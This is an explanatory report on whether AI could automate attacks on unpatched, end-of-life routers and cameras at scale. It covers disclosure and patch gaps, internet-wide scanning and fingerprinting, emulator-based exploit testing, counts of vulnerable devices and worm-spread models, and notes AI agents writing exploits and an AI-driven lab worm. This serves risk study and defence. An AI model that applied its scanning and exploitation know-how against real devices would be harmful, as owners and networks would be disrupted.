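# AI-automated exploitation of known flaws in outdated routers and other connected devices, and the risk of mass simultaneous failure

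## The scenario and the conditions it depends on

In a hypothetical mass failure of outdated connected devices, an AI system finds routers, cameras and similar equipment with publicly known security flaws, attacks them at scale and disables a very large number at about the same time. Many devices stay online long after their makers stop supporting them. *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street* (Tay, Nath and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about a million routers and cameras on the public internet remain open to published attacks even with their latest software installed. Criminals already take over such devices in bulk, but disabling them in bulk would depend on several further conditions.

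### Routers and the software inside them

A router connects a private network, such as the phones, computers and cameras in a home or office, to the internet. Routers, firewalls and similar equipment that sit between a private network and the internet are called edge devices. When a router fails, everything behind it loses its connection. An attacker who controls it can send its users to fraudulent websites or expose the devices behind it to the internet (Ye, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues, *Understanding Home Router Configuration Habits & Attitudes*, 2025). Internet providers supply many of these routers, and one provider can manage several million, according to *Toward Cybersecurity Testing and Monitoring of IoT Ecosystems* (2025).

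The brand that sells a router or other connected device often wrote little of its firmware, the built-in software that runs it. In *Anchors that Don't Lift*, Badola, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) traced the origins of the firmware in 306 small-office and home devices. A chip maker supplies a starting kit with a cut-down version of the Linux operating system, a contract manufacturer builds on the kit, and the brand sells the result. Five chip makers accounted for 94.7% of the devices, and 11 of the 40 kits relied on a Linux version that had already stopped receiving updates when the devices went into use. A new router can therefore carry old flaws, and devices from several brands can share the same flaw.

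### How a flaw becomes public, and why the fix may never arrive

Most flaws become known through a process security researchers call responsible disclosure, which Tay and colleagues describe in five steps. A researcher finds a flaw, then reports it privately to the maker with a list of the models that seem to have it. The maker checks its products and writes a fix. Both sides then publish, and owners install the fix or retire the device. If the maker does nothing, the researcher publishes anyway after a waiting period, commonly 90 days.

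When a flaw is published, it usually gets a CVE record, a public, numbered entry that identifies it. Publication often includes a proof of concept, which demonstrates that the flaw is real but may not be a usable attack. An exploit is a program or procedure that uses the flaw to make a device do something its owner did not allow. Defenders need the published details to test their equipment, but attackers read them too.

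Some affected models are missed or left unfixed in this process. For one flaw from 2017, Tay and colleagues identified 15 affected models from their own tests, the researcher's report and the maker's notice. The public notices listed ten of them. One model received a fix. The maker acknowledged six others but did not fix them because they had passed end of life, the point after which a maker stops issuing security updates for a model.

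The patch gap is the time between the publication of a fix and its installation on a given device. According to the security company Bitdefender, newer routers can close this gap by updating themselves, but older ones cannot, so their owners have to log in to a settings page and start the update. *Think Home Wi-Fi Is Safe?* (Stahie, 2025) reports a survey of 3,242 broadband users in which 84% had never updated their router. That figure probably overstates the number of unfixed devices, since some routers update without any action by their owners. Ye and colleagues showed people an update prompt of the kind that appears during setup. Among those who did not update their routers or knew nothing about updates, 41% of the Chinese-language respondents and 23% of the English-language ones said they would cancel it.

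The patch gap never closes for a device past end of life. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet that the US cybersecurity agency issued with its British counterpart and the FBI, puts a device in this class once its maker no longer monitors it for defects or supplies patches. Household electronics commonly reach that point while still in use, because they are used for five to ten years and security support may last only two to four, according to Pogorelec's *Smart TVs can harbor unpatched security flaws and track what you watch* (2026). The device doesn't notify its owner when support ends. "People might not even be aware that it's expired," Hui Jun Tay said in Arizona State University's *Researchers race against routers and hackers*.

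Owners who have not installed a fix pose a different policy problem from owners who cannot get one, and the sources disagree about which problem is larger. Geller (2026), in *Hackers seize on vulnerable IoT devices to spy, pivot and route traffic*, reported that flaws with available patches are by far the biggest risk to connected devices. In Tay and colleagues' data on routers and cameras, unsupported models account for 39 of the 53 cases in which a maker admitted a flaw and did not fix it. The sources may differ partly because Geller covers connected devices in general.

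### Three ways in

An N-day vulnerability is a publicly known flaw, which remains dangerous on every device that has not been fixed. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that attackers can use before the maker has released a fix. Google's threat analysts counted 90 zero-days in use by attackers in 2025, up from 78 the year before (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). N-days are far easier to obtain, and they stay useful to attackers for years. In traffic that the security company Zscaler blocked in the year to August 2026, the oldest flaw that attackers tried was 13 years old (Pogorelec, 2026, *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks*). When a newly found flaw in a device past end of life becomes public, it fits both definitions, because the maker will never release a fix. It makes sense to treat such a flaw as an N-day, as Tay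 and colleagues do.

A weak password lets an attacker log in as the owner would, even if the firmware works exactly as its maker intended. Many routers have shipped with administrator names and passwords that anyone can look up, and the Mirai malware, which first appeared a decade ago, spread by trying such defaults. Owners can fix this without the maker's help, but it is unclear how many have. In Stahie's survey, 81% of respondents had kept the default administrator password, whereas in the survey by Ye and colleagues, roughly 80% or more of those who had set up their own router said they had changed it. Ye and colleagues recruited through personal contacts, and over 40% of their whole sample had a background in information technology, so Stahie's figure is likely closer to the truth for the general public.

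The scenario depends on N-days, which are flaws that are already publicly known. Past attacks on routers and cameras have also used zero-days (flaws not yet known to the vendor) and weak passwords, and each calls for a different remedy. A good password does not protect against every flaw. In May 2025, for example, the FBI warned of attacks on end-of-life routers with TheMoon, malware that needs no password to get in (American Hospital Association, 2025).

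### The chain of conditions

For an N-day attack to end in mass failure, six conditions have to hold.

1. The device is exposed, meaning that it has a service that anyone on the public internet can reach.
2. The attacker identifies it correctly.
3. A working exploit exists for its exact version.
4. The attacker chooses to disable it.
5. The disabling works.
6. Enough devices fail before anyone can respond.

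Let N be the number of devices in use, and let e, i, w, d and r be the shares that meet the first, second, third, fifth and sixth conditions, each as a fraction of the devices that met the one before. The number of devices that fail together is N × e × i × w × d × r if the attacker chooses to disable them, and zero otherwise.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly the number of affected devices shrinks. If 20% of ten million devices are exposed, and the attacker identifies 80% of those, 1.6 million remain. An exploit that works on half of them leaves 800,000, and if attempts to disable those succeed half the time, 400,000 are left. If defenders stop the attack when it is three-quarters done, 300,000 devices fail, or 3% of the total. Perfect identification would raise that only to 375,000, because the attacker was already identifying 80% of exposed devices. Exploits that worked on every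 identified device would double it to 600,000. How much AI could add at each step therefore depends on how far that step's success rate is from 100%.

The same attack can affect every device that shares a flaw, so an exploit tends to work on nearly every device with a given firmware version or on none. This correlation, which the formula leaves out, could put the real total far above or below the average.

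The first condition, that an attacker can reach the device from the internet, rules out a great many devices. Most home equipment sits behind a router that blocks uninvited connections, and the router's own settings page may also be closed to outsiders. IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, weakens this protection in some homes by giving each device its own public address. *Where Have All the Firewalls Gone?* (2025) reports 802 smart lighting systems in 24 countries that strangers could reach in this way. Anyone who found the lights could open a page for uploading new firmware, but according to that page, a person had to press a button on the light to complete the change. The lights therefore met the first condition, but the button would probably have stopped an attacker at a later one.

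Attackers identify a device by fingerprinting it, which means inferring its maker, model and software version from how it answers over the network. They can sometimes skip this step and try an exploit on whatever responds, since a wrong guess results in little more than a failed attempt. Zscaler's researchers thought the attempts on the 13-year-old flaw were probably untargeted in this way.

The third condition is easy to overestimate or underestimate. Judging by its firmware version number, a device may appear to have hundreds of known flaws even though its maker left out the parts of Linux that contain them. Badola and colleagues examined the source code and found almost 99% fewer flaws than earlier studies had inferred from version numbers. But official lists can miss vulnerable devices, since an exploit published for one model may also work on others, including other makers' models. An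 exploit may also crash a device without giving the attacker control. Tay and colleagues ran published exploits against firmware in an emulator. Of the 2,191 combinations of exploit and firmware version that survived their checks, 393 gave the tester control of the emulated device and the rest caused crashes. With more work, an attacker can turn some crashes into control, but a crash in an emulated settings page does not show that a real router would stop carrying traffic.

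Motive is the condition that technical studies are least able to test. Attackers can make money from a hijacked router only while it works. HotHardware's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Weaponizing Old Routers, Consider One Of These Upgrades* quotes an FBI warning about attackers who use old routers in coordinated attacks or sell access to them. A state at war, or someone who wants to cause disruption for its own sake, could have a reason to disable routers instead.

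### Hijacking, temporary outage and bricking

Accounts of router attacks often run together three outcomes that differ greatly in their effect on the owner.

A hijacked device keeps working, so its owner may notice nothing for years. The attacker installs software on it and adds it to a botnet, a set of hijacked devices under one operator's control. ThaiCERT's *Operation WrtHug Targets Over 50,000 ASUS Routers to Build a Global Botnet* (2025) describes a campaign in which attackers used flaws that were already public to take over more than 50,000 older routers. Such a case is good evidence for the first three conditions but weak evidence for the last three, although an operator who controls a device may be able to disable it later.

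In a temporary outage, the device stops working until someone restarts it. That may take minutes if the owner thinks to unplug it, but much longer for a camera on a pole or a router in an unstaffed building. Restarting the device does not remove the flaw, so the same attack can work again.

Bricking damages a device's software so that it no longer works and must be repaired or replaced. Recovery then depends on stocks, deliveries and technicians, which is why the loss of some 600,000 routers in 2023 matters so much to the debate. For a provider with several million identical routers, an outage could last weeks longer if the routers must be replaced than if a restart fixes them. A count of "affected devices" is therefore of little use in assessing the scenario unless it separates bricked devices from those that only need a restart.

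### What AI might change

AI could plausibly change three parts of the chain: identification, exploit writing, and the number of operations one attacker can run at once. All three suit an LLM agent, a large language model that plans and acts through software tools over many steps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, and that the time from disclosure to exploitation, already down to days, would shrink further. The agency has access to intelligence, and its forecast covers attacks on unpatched systems of every kind.

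AI could probably help attackers most with writing exploits. Scanning has not needed AI for years. The security company Bitdefender recorded about 4.85 billion scan attempts in nine months across some 10.4 million home routers, though these figures do not show how many routers were broken into. Adapting an attack to each of the many models and versions in use, however, has taken skilled labour. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can find flaws and turn them into working exploits without expert guidance. They called it "a real but incremental step". In a closed laboratory, a University of Toronto team has also built an AI-driven worm (malicious software that spreads between devices without human help) that tailors its attack to each target.

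AI also adds to the supply of N-days. ThaiCERT's *National Cyber Security Centre warns that AI is accelerating vulnerability discovery* (2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, expects faster discovery of flaws to bring a "patch wave", a surge of fixes in a short period. Attackers can learn from each published fix where to look on the devices that never install it.

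Better AI leaves the other conditions largely unchanged. It does not affect how many routers accept connections from outside, give criminals a reason to destroy a source of income, or determine whether a device recovers after a restart. It could make the response easier or harder, because defenders have the same tools. Schneier and Raghavan expect defenders to gain the advantage eventually where patching is easy, but they see appliances and industrial equipment that rarely receive updates as the hard case. They advise putting such devices behind a restrictive, constantly updated firewall. This works for a fridge or a thermostat but is less useful for an old home router, which is often the only barrier between those devices and the internet.

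Each kind of evidence on the scenario covers only part of the chain.

| Evidence | What it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internet measurements | Exposure and identification; partly, whether an exploit exists | Whether anyone would attack, and whether the devices would stay down |
| Models of spread | How many devices fail before a response | Whether the assumed speeds and shares fit real devices |
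| Records of botnets | Exposure, identification and working exploits together | Disabling, since the operators wanted live devices |
| Past destructive attacks and accidents | The choice to disable, and whether disabling works | Whether it could happen across many makers at once |
| Laboratory tests of AI | Identification and exploit writing | Performance on real devices at scale |
| Records of real attacks with AI | Whether attackers use AI for these steps, and how fast they move | Attacks that nobody detected |
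| Trials of remedies | Exposure, the patch gap and speed of response | How a remedy would hold up in a sudden mass attack |
| Expert argument | The attacker's motives, and how the conditions fit together | Whether the assumptions behind it are true |

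## Measurements: finding outdated devices and matching them to known flaws

To learn how many outdated devices an attacker could reach, researchers scan the internet as one would, identify each device that answers, and look up its known flaws. Scanning is fast and finds most devices that accept connections. Determining which flaws a device actually has is much harder and causes most of the uncertainty in published counts.

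### How an internet-wide scan works

IPv4, the older internet addressing system, has about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for a scanner to try them all. The scanner sends each address a short request to connect and records which ones reply. Each address has about 65,000 numbered ports, like extensions on an office telephone line. A router might offer its settings page on one port and a remote-management service on another. A basic scan tries one port on every address.

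ZMap, an open-source scanner released in 2013, made such scans routine. It goes through the addresses in a scrambled order by repeatedly multiplying by a fixed number and taking the remainder after division by a prime slightly above 4.3 billion. This reaches every address exactly once, so ZMap doesn't need to keep a list of those it has tried. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) reports that the scanner can send 1.488 million probes a second on a one-gigabit connection. At that rate, trying one port on every IPv4 address takes about 48 minutes.

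By April 2024 researchers had based 307 papers on ZMap data. In the first quarter of that year the tool accounted for 35% of the most common type of internet-wide scan traffic, most of it from security companies and cloud providers. Attackers use it too, and variants of two botnets incorporated it between 2021 and 2023.

A single scan misses about 2.7% of web servers, mostly because of brief network faults. Some networks also block scanners, but this hides less than 5% of services even in bad cases. A scan misses far more if it checks only the port officially assigned to web services, because only about 3% of them run on that port.

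### What device search engines record

Scanning every port takes months, and many cloud companies forbid scans from their machines. Researchers therefore often rely on search engines for connected devices, such as Shodan, Censys and ZoomEye, which scan continuously and let users search the results.

Censys scans the internet in two stages (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025, *Censys*). In the first, it sends about 26.5 million probes a second to find addresses and ports that reply, covering the most common ports every day and all 65,000 ports about every nine months. In the second, it connects to whatever replied, identifies the protocol, completes the normal opening exchange and stores the answer. It does not try passwords or exploits. Censys then adds the date of the last contact and what it can infer from the answer, including the device's maker, model, software version, location and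 known flaws.

Internet scans find new devices quickly. When the Censys team put 100 decoy servers online in September 2024, Censys found them after 12 hours on average and Shodan after 77. Scans cover IPv6 much less completely because it has too many addresses to try them all. Censys checks only the IPv6 addresses it has learned about in other ways, such as from website names. A count can therefore easily miss devices reachable only over IPv6, which may include the smart lights described earlier.

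The records also go out of date, because internet providers move customers to new addresses and people unplug devices. In an August 2024 comparison, the Censys team looked up 10,000 random addresses in several engines and then checked whether the listed services still answered. They estimated that 92% of Censys's entries were accurate, compared with 68% of Shodan's and only 10% of ZoomEye's. Some ZoomEye entries were more than three years old.

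Censys competes with the other engines, so its staff have an interest in this result. An earlier check by outsiders had a similar but less extreme result. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *A Measurement Study on the (In)security of End-of-Life (EoL) Embedded Devices*, picked ten end-of-life models at random and contacted up to 500 of the devices that ZoomEye listed for each. They confirmed between 24% and 70% of those devices, depending on the model, or about 44% overall when weighted by the number of devices listed.

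The same test shows how much the engines disagree. For one camera model, BinaryEdge (since closed) listed 84 devices, Shodan 213 and ZoomEye 8,486. Correcting for wrong and outdated entries reduced ZoomEye's figure to about 2,000, still many times what the other two had found. Researchers therefore have good reason to use ZoomEye, provided they check its entries before counting them.

### From an answer to a CVE record

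Fingerprinting compares a device's responses with a library of known patterns. A login page may show the model in its title, a security certificate may contain the maker's name, and the banner, a greeting that many services send, may give a program's name and version. Censys checks responses against just over 10,000 such patterns.

The method works fairly well for finding the maker. *Superspreaders* (2021) collected login-page images and banners from devices infected with the Mirai malware and identified 31,950 infected devices from 70 makers in 68 countries. Nine of the makers accounted for almost half of the infections. But matching a device to a flaw also requires the model and firmware version.

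A CVE record usually names a product and a range of affected versions. The US standards agency NIST maintains a dictionary of product names so that software can match devices to these records automatically. For example, if a record covers version 1.4 and earlier of a router, a scanner that reads that router's name and "1.2" from a login page reports a match, but it reports no match if it reads "1.5". The scanner doesn't test the flaw itself, so the accuracy of the result depends on the text in the record and on the login page. NIST's dictionary also omits large numbers of devices, according to the Censys team.

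A pattern that is too loose can inflate a count. Shodan listed 216,000 devices running CODESYS, a system for industrial controllers, but only about 2,600 responded as such a controller should. Durumeric and colleagues traced the error to a pattern that matched two common words, which hundreds of thousands of ordinary web servers also send.

### Why the matching goes wrong

Many devices don't reveal their firmware version to outsiders. Researchers can either count every flaw ever recorded for such a device's model, which overcounts, or leave the device out, which undercounts. Williams and Koch (2026), in *A Scan-Based Analysis of Internet-Exposed IoT Devices Using Shodan Data*, warn that missing or ambiguous version data can lead to false matches. They add that some flaws depend on settings that aren't visible from outside.

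A visible version number can mislead too. Makers sometimes copy a fix into an old program without changing its version number, so a repaired device still looks vulnerable. Other devices look repaired but are still vulnerable. Wang and colleagues found patches for end-of-life devices that attackers could bypass. Tay and colleagues found a notice announcing a fixed version that they could not find anywhere, including on the maker's website, and the newest firmware they could find for that device still had the flaw.

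Rebadged devices can be hard to match to their known flaws. In *Large scale Security Analysis of IoT Firmware*, Nussko describes testing a security camera whose seller did not know that the original manufacturer had left a debugging interface in it or had since released firmware to fix its flaws. Someone who looked up the seller's brand could have missed both facts. The problem extends to parts of the firmware. In *Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996*, Yu, Del Nin and colleagues (2022) examined 10,685 firmware images (the files that contain a device's firmware) and found many programs shared by several products, and sometimes by several makers. Model names can also be ambiguous, since one name can cover regional variants, some past end of life and others still supported.

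Official lists of affected models are incomplete even when the names are clear. Wang and colleagues looked up 433 end-of-life models from one maker in public databases and found recorded flaws for 112 of them. By studying the maker's patches, they found 13 more affected models. Of the 294 flaws they collected, 68 had no CVE number, so a search of CVE records alone would have missed nearly a quarter.

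Scans pick up some hosts that aren't ordinary devices. Some are honeypots, decoys that security researchers run to attract attackers by imitating vulnerable equipment. Others are machines that give near-identical, meaningless answers on port after port. Only 0.2% of hosts in the Censys team's test scan did this, but their answers outnumber real services in a scan of all ports, so a count is useless unless it filters them out.

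Address sharing hides many devices from scans. A home router normally uses one public address for everything behind it, so a scan reaches the router but not the television or the doorbell. Pan, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *TORCHLIGHT*, distinguish devices that owners control through the maker's servers, which usually stay hidden, from those that accept connections directly, such as routers, surveillance recorders and network storage. Missing the hidden devices makes counts of outdated equipment too low, but it matters less for counts of exposed devices, because an attacker on the public internet can't connect to hidden devices either, at least until something else on the same network is hijacked.

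### A small test with Shodan data

Even when the version is missing, other visible features might show which devices are likely to have flaws. Williams and Koch tested this on 100 internet addresses from Shodan, ten in each of ten countries. All of them exposed a remote-management service that internet providers use to configure customers' routers. They trained a classifier to predict which addresses Shodan had linked to known flaws, using features such as the number of open ports and whether a recognisable product name appeared.

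The classifier's balanced accuracy was about 0.61, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flagged devices and the share of unflagged devices that the classifier labels correctly. For example, a classifier that correctly labeled 60% of flagged devices and 62% of unflagged ones would score 0.61 and mislabel nearly four devices in ten.

Even this modest result is imprecise because the sample was so small. Testing on all 100 devices would have given a standard error of about five percentage points, and the researchers tested on only some of them, so the actual standard error is larger. The sample also gave every country the same weight and covered only one type of service, so it does not represent routers in general.

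The more serious weakness is that the correct answers came from Shodan's own labels, and nobody tested whether the devices had the flaws. Addresses with a recognisable product name were more likely to carry a flaw label, as one would expect if Shodan needs a name to look up flaws. The classifier may therefore have learned which devices expose the most identifying information. At best, the number of open ports could help a defender decide what to check first.

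### What language models can and cannot add

Much of fingerprinting involves interpreting untidy text, which language models are good at. *What's on My Network?* (Mahmood, Peddinti and colleagues, 2025) used records from over 6,000 homes where residents had run a monitoring program on their own networks. The clues included device nicknames, the web domains devices contacted and the maker's code in each network chip. These clues often point to the wrong company. For instance, the chip code may identify the chip's manufacturer instead of the brand on the box. In a set of 245 devices labelled by experts, no single clue gave the right brand for more than a third of the devices that had that clue, and a widely used commercial lookup service was right 29% of the time.

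The researchers then trained a small language model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, to identify each device's maker from the combined clues. It was correct for 98.7% of devices across 2,015 makers. Accuracy fell to 90.7% when every maker counted equally, so the model did worse on rare brands.

This is a large improvement over fixed rules, but a high score partly shows that the small model had learned to agree with a larger language model, which supplied the answers treated as correct for the full collection. The researchers had checked the larger model's labelling method against the experts' labels. The task was to name the maker, whereas matching a device to a known flaw requires its model and firmware version. The data also came from inside the home network, which an outside attacker cannot see.

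A system called BLMProbe labels responses to internet scans. One language-model agent searches the web for the right label for an unfamiliar response, and a second checks whether the label is consistent. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the field, reports an accuracy of 95.86% across several protocols. The system also produces new, reusable fingerprints, which may matter more than its accuracy because fixed fingerprint libraries have so many gaps.

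AI could probably reduce the errors caused by badly organised information. It can recognise when two brand names refer to the same hardware, write patterns for devices missing from the libraries, and read makers' notices and release notes to extend the lists of affected models. That work is slow by hand. Tay and colleagues spent about 12 person-months assembling and labelling firmware, and another five collecting outside information on which devices had flaws. Mahmood and colleagues used AI models from 2024, so current ones would likely do better.

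Other errors come from missing information, which better analysis can't supply. If a device doesn't reveal its version, a language model can only guess. A program with a copied-in fix may look identical from outside to one without it. Outdated search-engine entries require a new scan, and address sharing hides a device from every scanner.

Better identification may also help defenders more than attackers. A security team that acts on a false match wastes hours, which is why Censys's customers care more about accuracy than coverage. Many botnets, by contrast, try their exploits on any device that responds.

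### Running the firmware itself

Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by running a device's firmware and trying an exploit on it. Doing this on strangers' routers is illegal in most countries, and buying hundreds of models would cost too much. Rehosting gets around both problems. The researcher downloads the firmware from the maker's website, unpacks it and runs it in an emulator, a program that imitates the device's processor.

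Full-system rehosting means trying to run all of a device's firmware in an emulator. It often fails because the software needs chips that the emulator does not have. Selective rehosting runs only the programs behind one service, such as the settings page. It works more often but reveals nothing about the rest of the device. Both methods take skill, and AI agents have had trouble with rehosting in laboratory tests.

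Daming Chen and colleagues presented FIRMADYNE, the earlier study of this design, in 2016. According to Yu and colleagues, it unpacked 8,893 of 23,035 firmware images. Tay and colleagues added a systematic comparison with the public record to learn how many affected models the makers and researchers had failed to name.

The researchers collected 9,156 firmware images from eight brands of routers and cameras. Only 3,569 of them (39%), covering 566 models, ran in the emulator. The researchers also assembled 54 exploits for flaws published between 2010 and 2025. They took 26 from an open collection. They wrote the other 28 from public information, choosing only flaws whose exploits an average programmer could recreate in less than a day. They then ran all 54 exploits against every image.

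The software recorded a hit if the exploit planted a harmless test file, if a program crashed, or if the settings page stopped responding. This produced 3,708 hits, many of them false, since a badly emulated program can crash for reasons unrelated to the exploit. The researchers inspected the 50 images with the most hits by hand and threw out 27. They also compared each remaining crash with one on a device known to have the flaw, and discarded those that looked different. That left 2,191 hits, most of them crashes in which the tester did not gain control.

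Many of these hits repeated the same flaw in successive versions of one model's firmware. Counting each combination of model and exploit once gave 467 device-exploit pairs across 312 of the 566 models. For 422 of these pairs, involving 290 models, the makers had not announced that the model was affected, although CVE records or other public write-ups already mentioned 22 of those pairs. In 260 cases, involving 181 models, the exploit still worked on the latest firmware, so owners can't protect those devices by installing an update.

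Of the 312 vulnerable models, 139 were still within their support period when the exploit became public, so age alone does not explain the vulnerabilities. For 109 of those 139, the flaw remained undisclosed and unpatched. Of the 41 exploits that worked on at least one end-of-life device, 13 also worked on a supported one. Results varied widely by brand. The exploits worked on 21 of one brand's 25 models and on none of another's 34.

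The team checked 60 of the 422 undisclosed pairs by hand and confirmed 47, or 78%, although the paper gives 81.7%. A rate of 78% suggests that about 330 of the 422 pairs are correct. Nine of the 13 failures were real crashes with a different cause, so those devices did have a flaw, but not the one being tested.

The central finding still holds after this correction. Public lists leave out a large share of the models that public exploits affect, so an owner who finds no warning about a router can't conclude that it is safe.

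### What the figure of a million devices means

The team estimated how many such devices are in use by averaging four weekly ZoomEye queries from April and May 2025. The average was 1.04 million devices (95% confidence interval: 0.84 to 1.24 million) for the 181 models that were vulnerable on their latest firmware, and 1.71 million for all 290 models with undisclosed flaws. Pairs that makers had disclosed accounted for only about 250,000 devices.

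None of these devices has been shown to be exploitable. ZoomEye found equipment that appeared to be a certain model, and the emulator showed that firmware for that model had a flaw. For several reasons, the flaw might not be exploitable on the devices ZoomEye found.

The first is the firmware on the actual device. Tay and colleagues assumed that an exploit that worked on the latest version would work on all earlier ones. That is usually reasonable, but an update can introduce a flaw, and a device that never received the update won't have it.

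The vulnerable service may also be out of reach. A router can reveal its model through one service while the flaw is in another that accepts connections only from inside the home. Some exploits work only after a login, and the test system logged in automatically. A real attacker would need the owner's password, or a default one the owner had never changed.

An emulator may also behave differently from a physical device. Four of the 13 failures in the hand check were crashes that the team could not reproduce. In some cases the emulator lacked a stored setting that a real router would have had. Even a real crash of the settings page does not necessarily interrupt the router's traffic.

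Outdated search results could make a bigger difference than any of these. The team modelled its count on the method of Wang and colleagues, but it describes only the weekly query and does not mention contacting the devices to confirm them. If only 44% of the entries were correct, as in the earlier test of ten models, the count would fall from 1.04 million to roughly 450,000. At the 10% that the Censys team measured, it would be about 100,000. The 44% rate is probably the better guide because it came from routers and cameras, whereas the 10% rate covers services of every kind. However, the 44% rate dates from 2020, and ZoomEye may have changed since.

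Other errors make the estimate too low. More than 60% of the collected firmware would not run, the study covered only eight brands, and its 54 exploits are a small fraction of those that exist. Tay and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound and expect the true number of vulnerable devices to be much higher, because most home equipment is behind a shared IP address.

The lower bound is convincing for devices of affected models, but less so for devices that an outside attacker could control or disable, because hidden devices don't add to that second number and many of the hits were crashes. A cautious reading is that at least several hundred thousand devices of vulnerable models were probably online and visible in 2025, and that nobody has measured how many of them an attacker could take over.

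### How many outdated devices are online

Wang and colleagues made the first systematic count of end-of-life devices. Every week from June 2020 to May 2021, they searched for 894 models from lists published by three makers and checked whether the addresses still answered. They found 2.17 million active devices belonging to 159 of the models. Nearly 300,000 were still online more than five years after support had ended. This fits the account from Arizona State University that people often keep network equipment for six, eight or even ten years.

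The researchers also looked up known flaws for one of the three makers. Of that maker's 1.27 million active end-of-life devices, 92% belonged to models with at least one known flaw. Of the 294 flaws, 182 became known after support ended, when a fix was unlikely.

Tay and colleagues provide the best recent figures. They counted only devices of models on which at least one of their exploits had worked, and found 1.88 million that were end-of-life and about 60,800 that were still supported.

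| Source | Period | Devices counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 2020–21 | End-of-life devices from three makers | 2.17 million |
| Wang and colleagues | 2020–21 | End-of-life devices from one maker, of models with a known flaw | 1.17 million |
| Tay and colleagues | 2025 | End-of-life devices of models on which an exploit worked | 1.88 million |
| Tay and colleagues | 2025 | Supported devices of models on which an exploit worked | 60,800 |
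| Tay and colleagues | 2025 | Devices of models with an undisclosed flaw in their latest firmware | 1.04 million |

These numbers do not show a trend, because the two studies covered different makers and counted different things. The ratio of unsupported to supported devices, about 30 to 1, is more informative than the totals. Outdated search results would inflate both counts, though perhaps more for older models. Even if the true ratio were 10 to 1, most of the visible devices open to these exploits would be ones their makers no longer fix. This bears on the earlier disagreement, since unavailable fixes seem to be a bigger problem than uninstalled ones for routers and cameras that strangers can reach.

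A survey can count a router more than once if the router's provider changes its address partway through, so a ten-month total may include duplicates. Both studies also started from brands that sell to the public, so they probably miss many of the routers that internet providers supply under their own names.

Pan and colleagues made a much larger estimate, that 45 flaws they had observed in anonymised traffic affected 12.71 million devices in 148 countries. But 29 of the 45 were zero-days, and some only leaked information, so this figure is a poor guide to the number of outdated devices or to how many an attacker could disable with public exploits.

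### How long updates wait

There is less evidence on how long owners leave available updates uninstalled. Measuring this directly requires checking the same device's firmware version repeatedly, and many devices do not expose it. The surveys described earlier record what owners say they do, which is a poor substitute for direct measurement.

Existing measurements show a long tail of neglected devices. *Software Update Practices on Smart Home IoT Devices* (2022) reports that devices were slow to move to new versions. Three of them used a version of cURL, a common program for transferring data, that was more than 90 releases behind and about 12 years old. *Automated Dynamic Firmware Analysis at Scale* (2015) cites an older measurement in which 96% of the reachable devices with a factory-set administrator password were still vulnerable four months later. This is discouraging because changing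 a password is easier than updating firmware on many devices, but the measurement comes from a time when fewer devices updated themselves.

Owners are responsible for only part of the delay. Firmware contains many components written by others, and makers are slow to replace them. According to *AutoFirm* (2024), 80% of reused software libraries took more than two years to receive a newer version. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2022) found that such components were five years out of date on average. Some of the old code is harmless, because a device may never use the flawed part. Some makers also give owners nothing to install. Of the 70 makers in *Superspreaders*, only 53% offered firmware or other software for download on their websites.

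An owner who installs every update on the day it appears can therefore still be running components with flaws that have been public for years. The patch gap does not include router makers' earlier delay in releasing updates. An attacker who reads about a flaw in a shared component can start looking for affected routers long before their makers release an update.

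## Models of how fast an attack could spread and why devices fail together

An attacker who has found many vulnerable devices still has to reach them before anyone reacts. Researchers have modelled this spread mainly for worms, using equations from epidemiology. These equations describe speed fairly well, but the size of the loss depends more on how many devices share a flaw.

### The epidemic equation

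A worm that picks its targets at random spreads slowly at first, because few machines carry it. It then speeds up, and slows again once most of its attempts hit machines that are already infected. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled this with the logistic equation:

da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable devices that the worm has infected, t is time in hours, and da/dt is the rate at which that share grows. K is the number of vulnerable devices that one infected device finds and infects per hour at the start, when almost none of the others are infected. The term 1 − a is the share still left to infect. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

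a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

where e is about 2.718 and T is the moment when half the vulnerable devices are infected.

K depends on how common the flaw is. If each infected device tries s addresses an hour, chosen at random from a total of A, and N of the A addresses belong to vulnerable devices, then K = s × N / A. Fixing devices lowers N, and K falls in proportion.

If a million devices are vulnerable, 10,000 of them are infected, and K is 2, the worm gains about 19,800 devices an hour (10,000 × 2 × 0.99). The rate rises to 500,000 an hour when half the devices are infected and falls to 180,000 at 90%. If owners had fixed half the devices before the attack, K would be 1, and the same 10,000 infected devices would infect only about 9,800 more an hour. The time from 10,000 infections to 90% of the vulnerable devices would rise from 3.4 hours to 6.1, and the worm would end up with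 half as many devices.

Something similar happened in 2001 with Code Red, a worm that infected web servers running Microsoft software. Staniford and colleagues estimated K at about 1.8 on 19 July. The worm stopped spreading that night and resumed on 1 August, when K was only about 0.7. Its code was the same, so they inferred that owners had since fixed slightly more than half of the servers. The number of vulnerable routers past end of life would not fall between two attacks unless their owners replaced them or took them offline.

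The equation treats every infected device as equally fast, leaves out firewalls, and assumes that an infected device stays infected and keeps attacking others. A device that no longer works can't infect anything, so a worm that destroyed each device immediately would slow its own spread.

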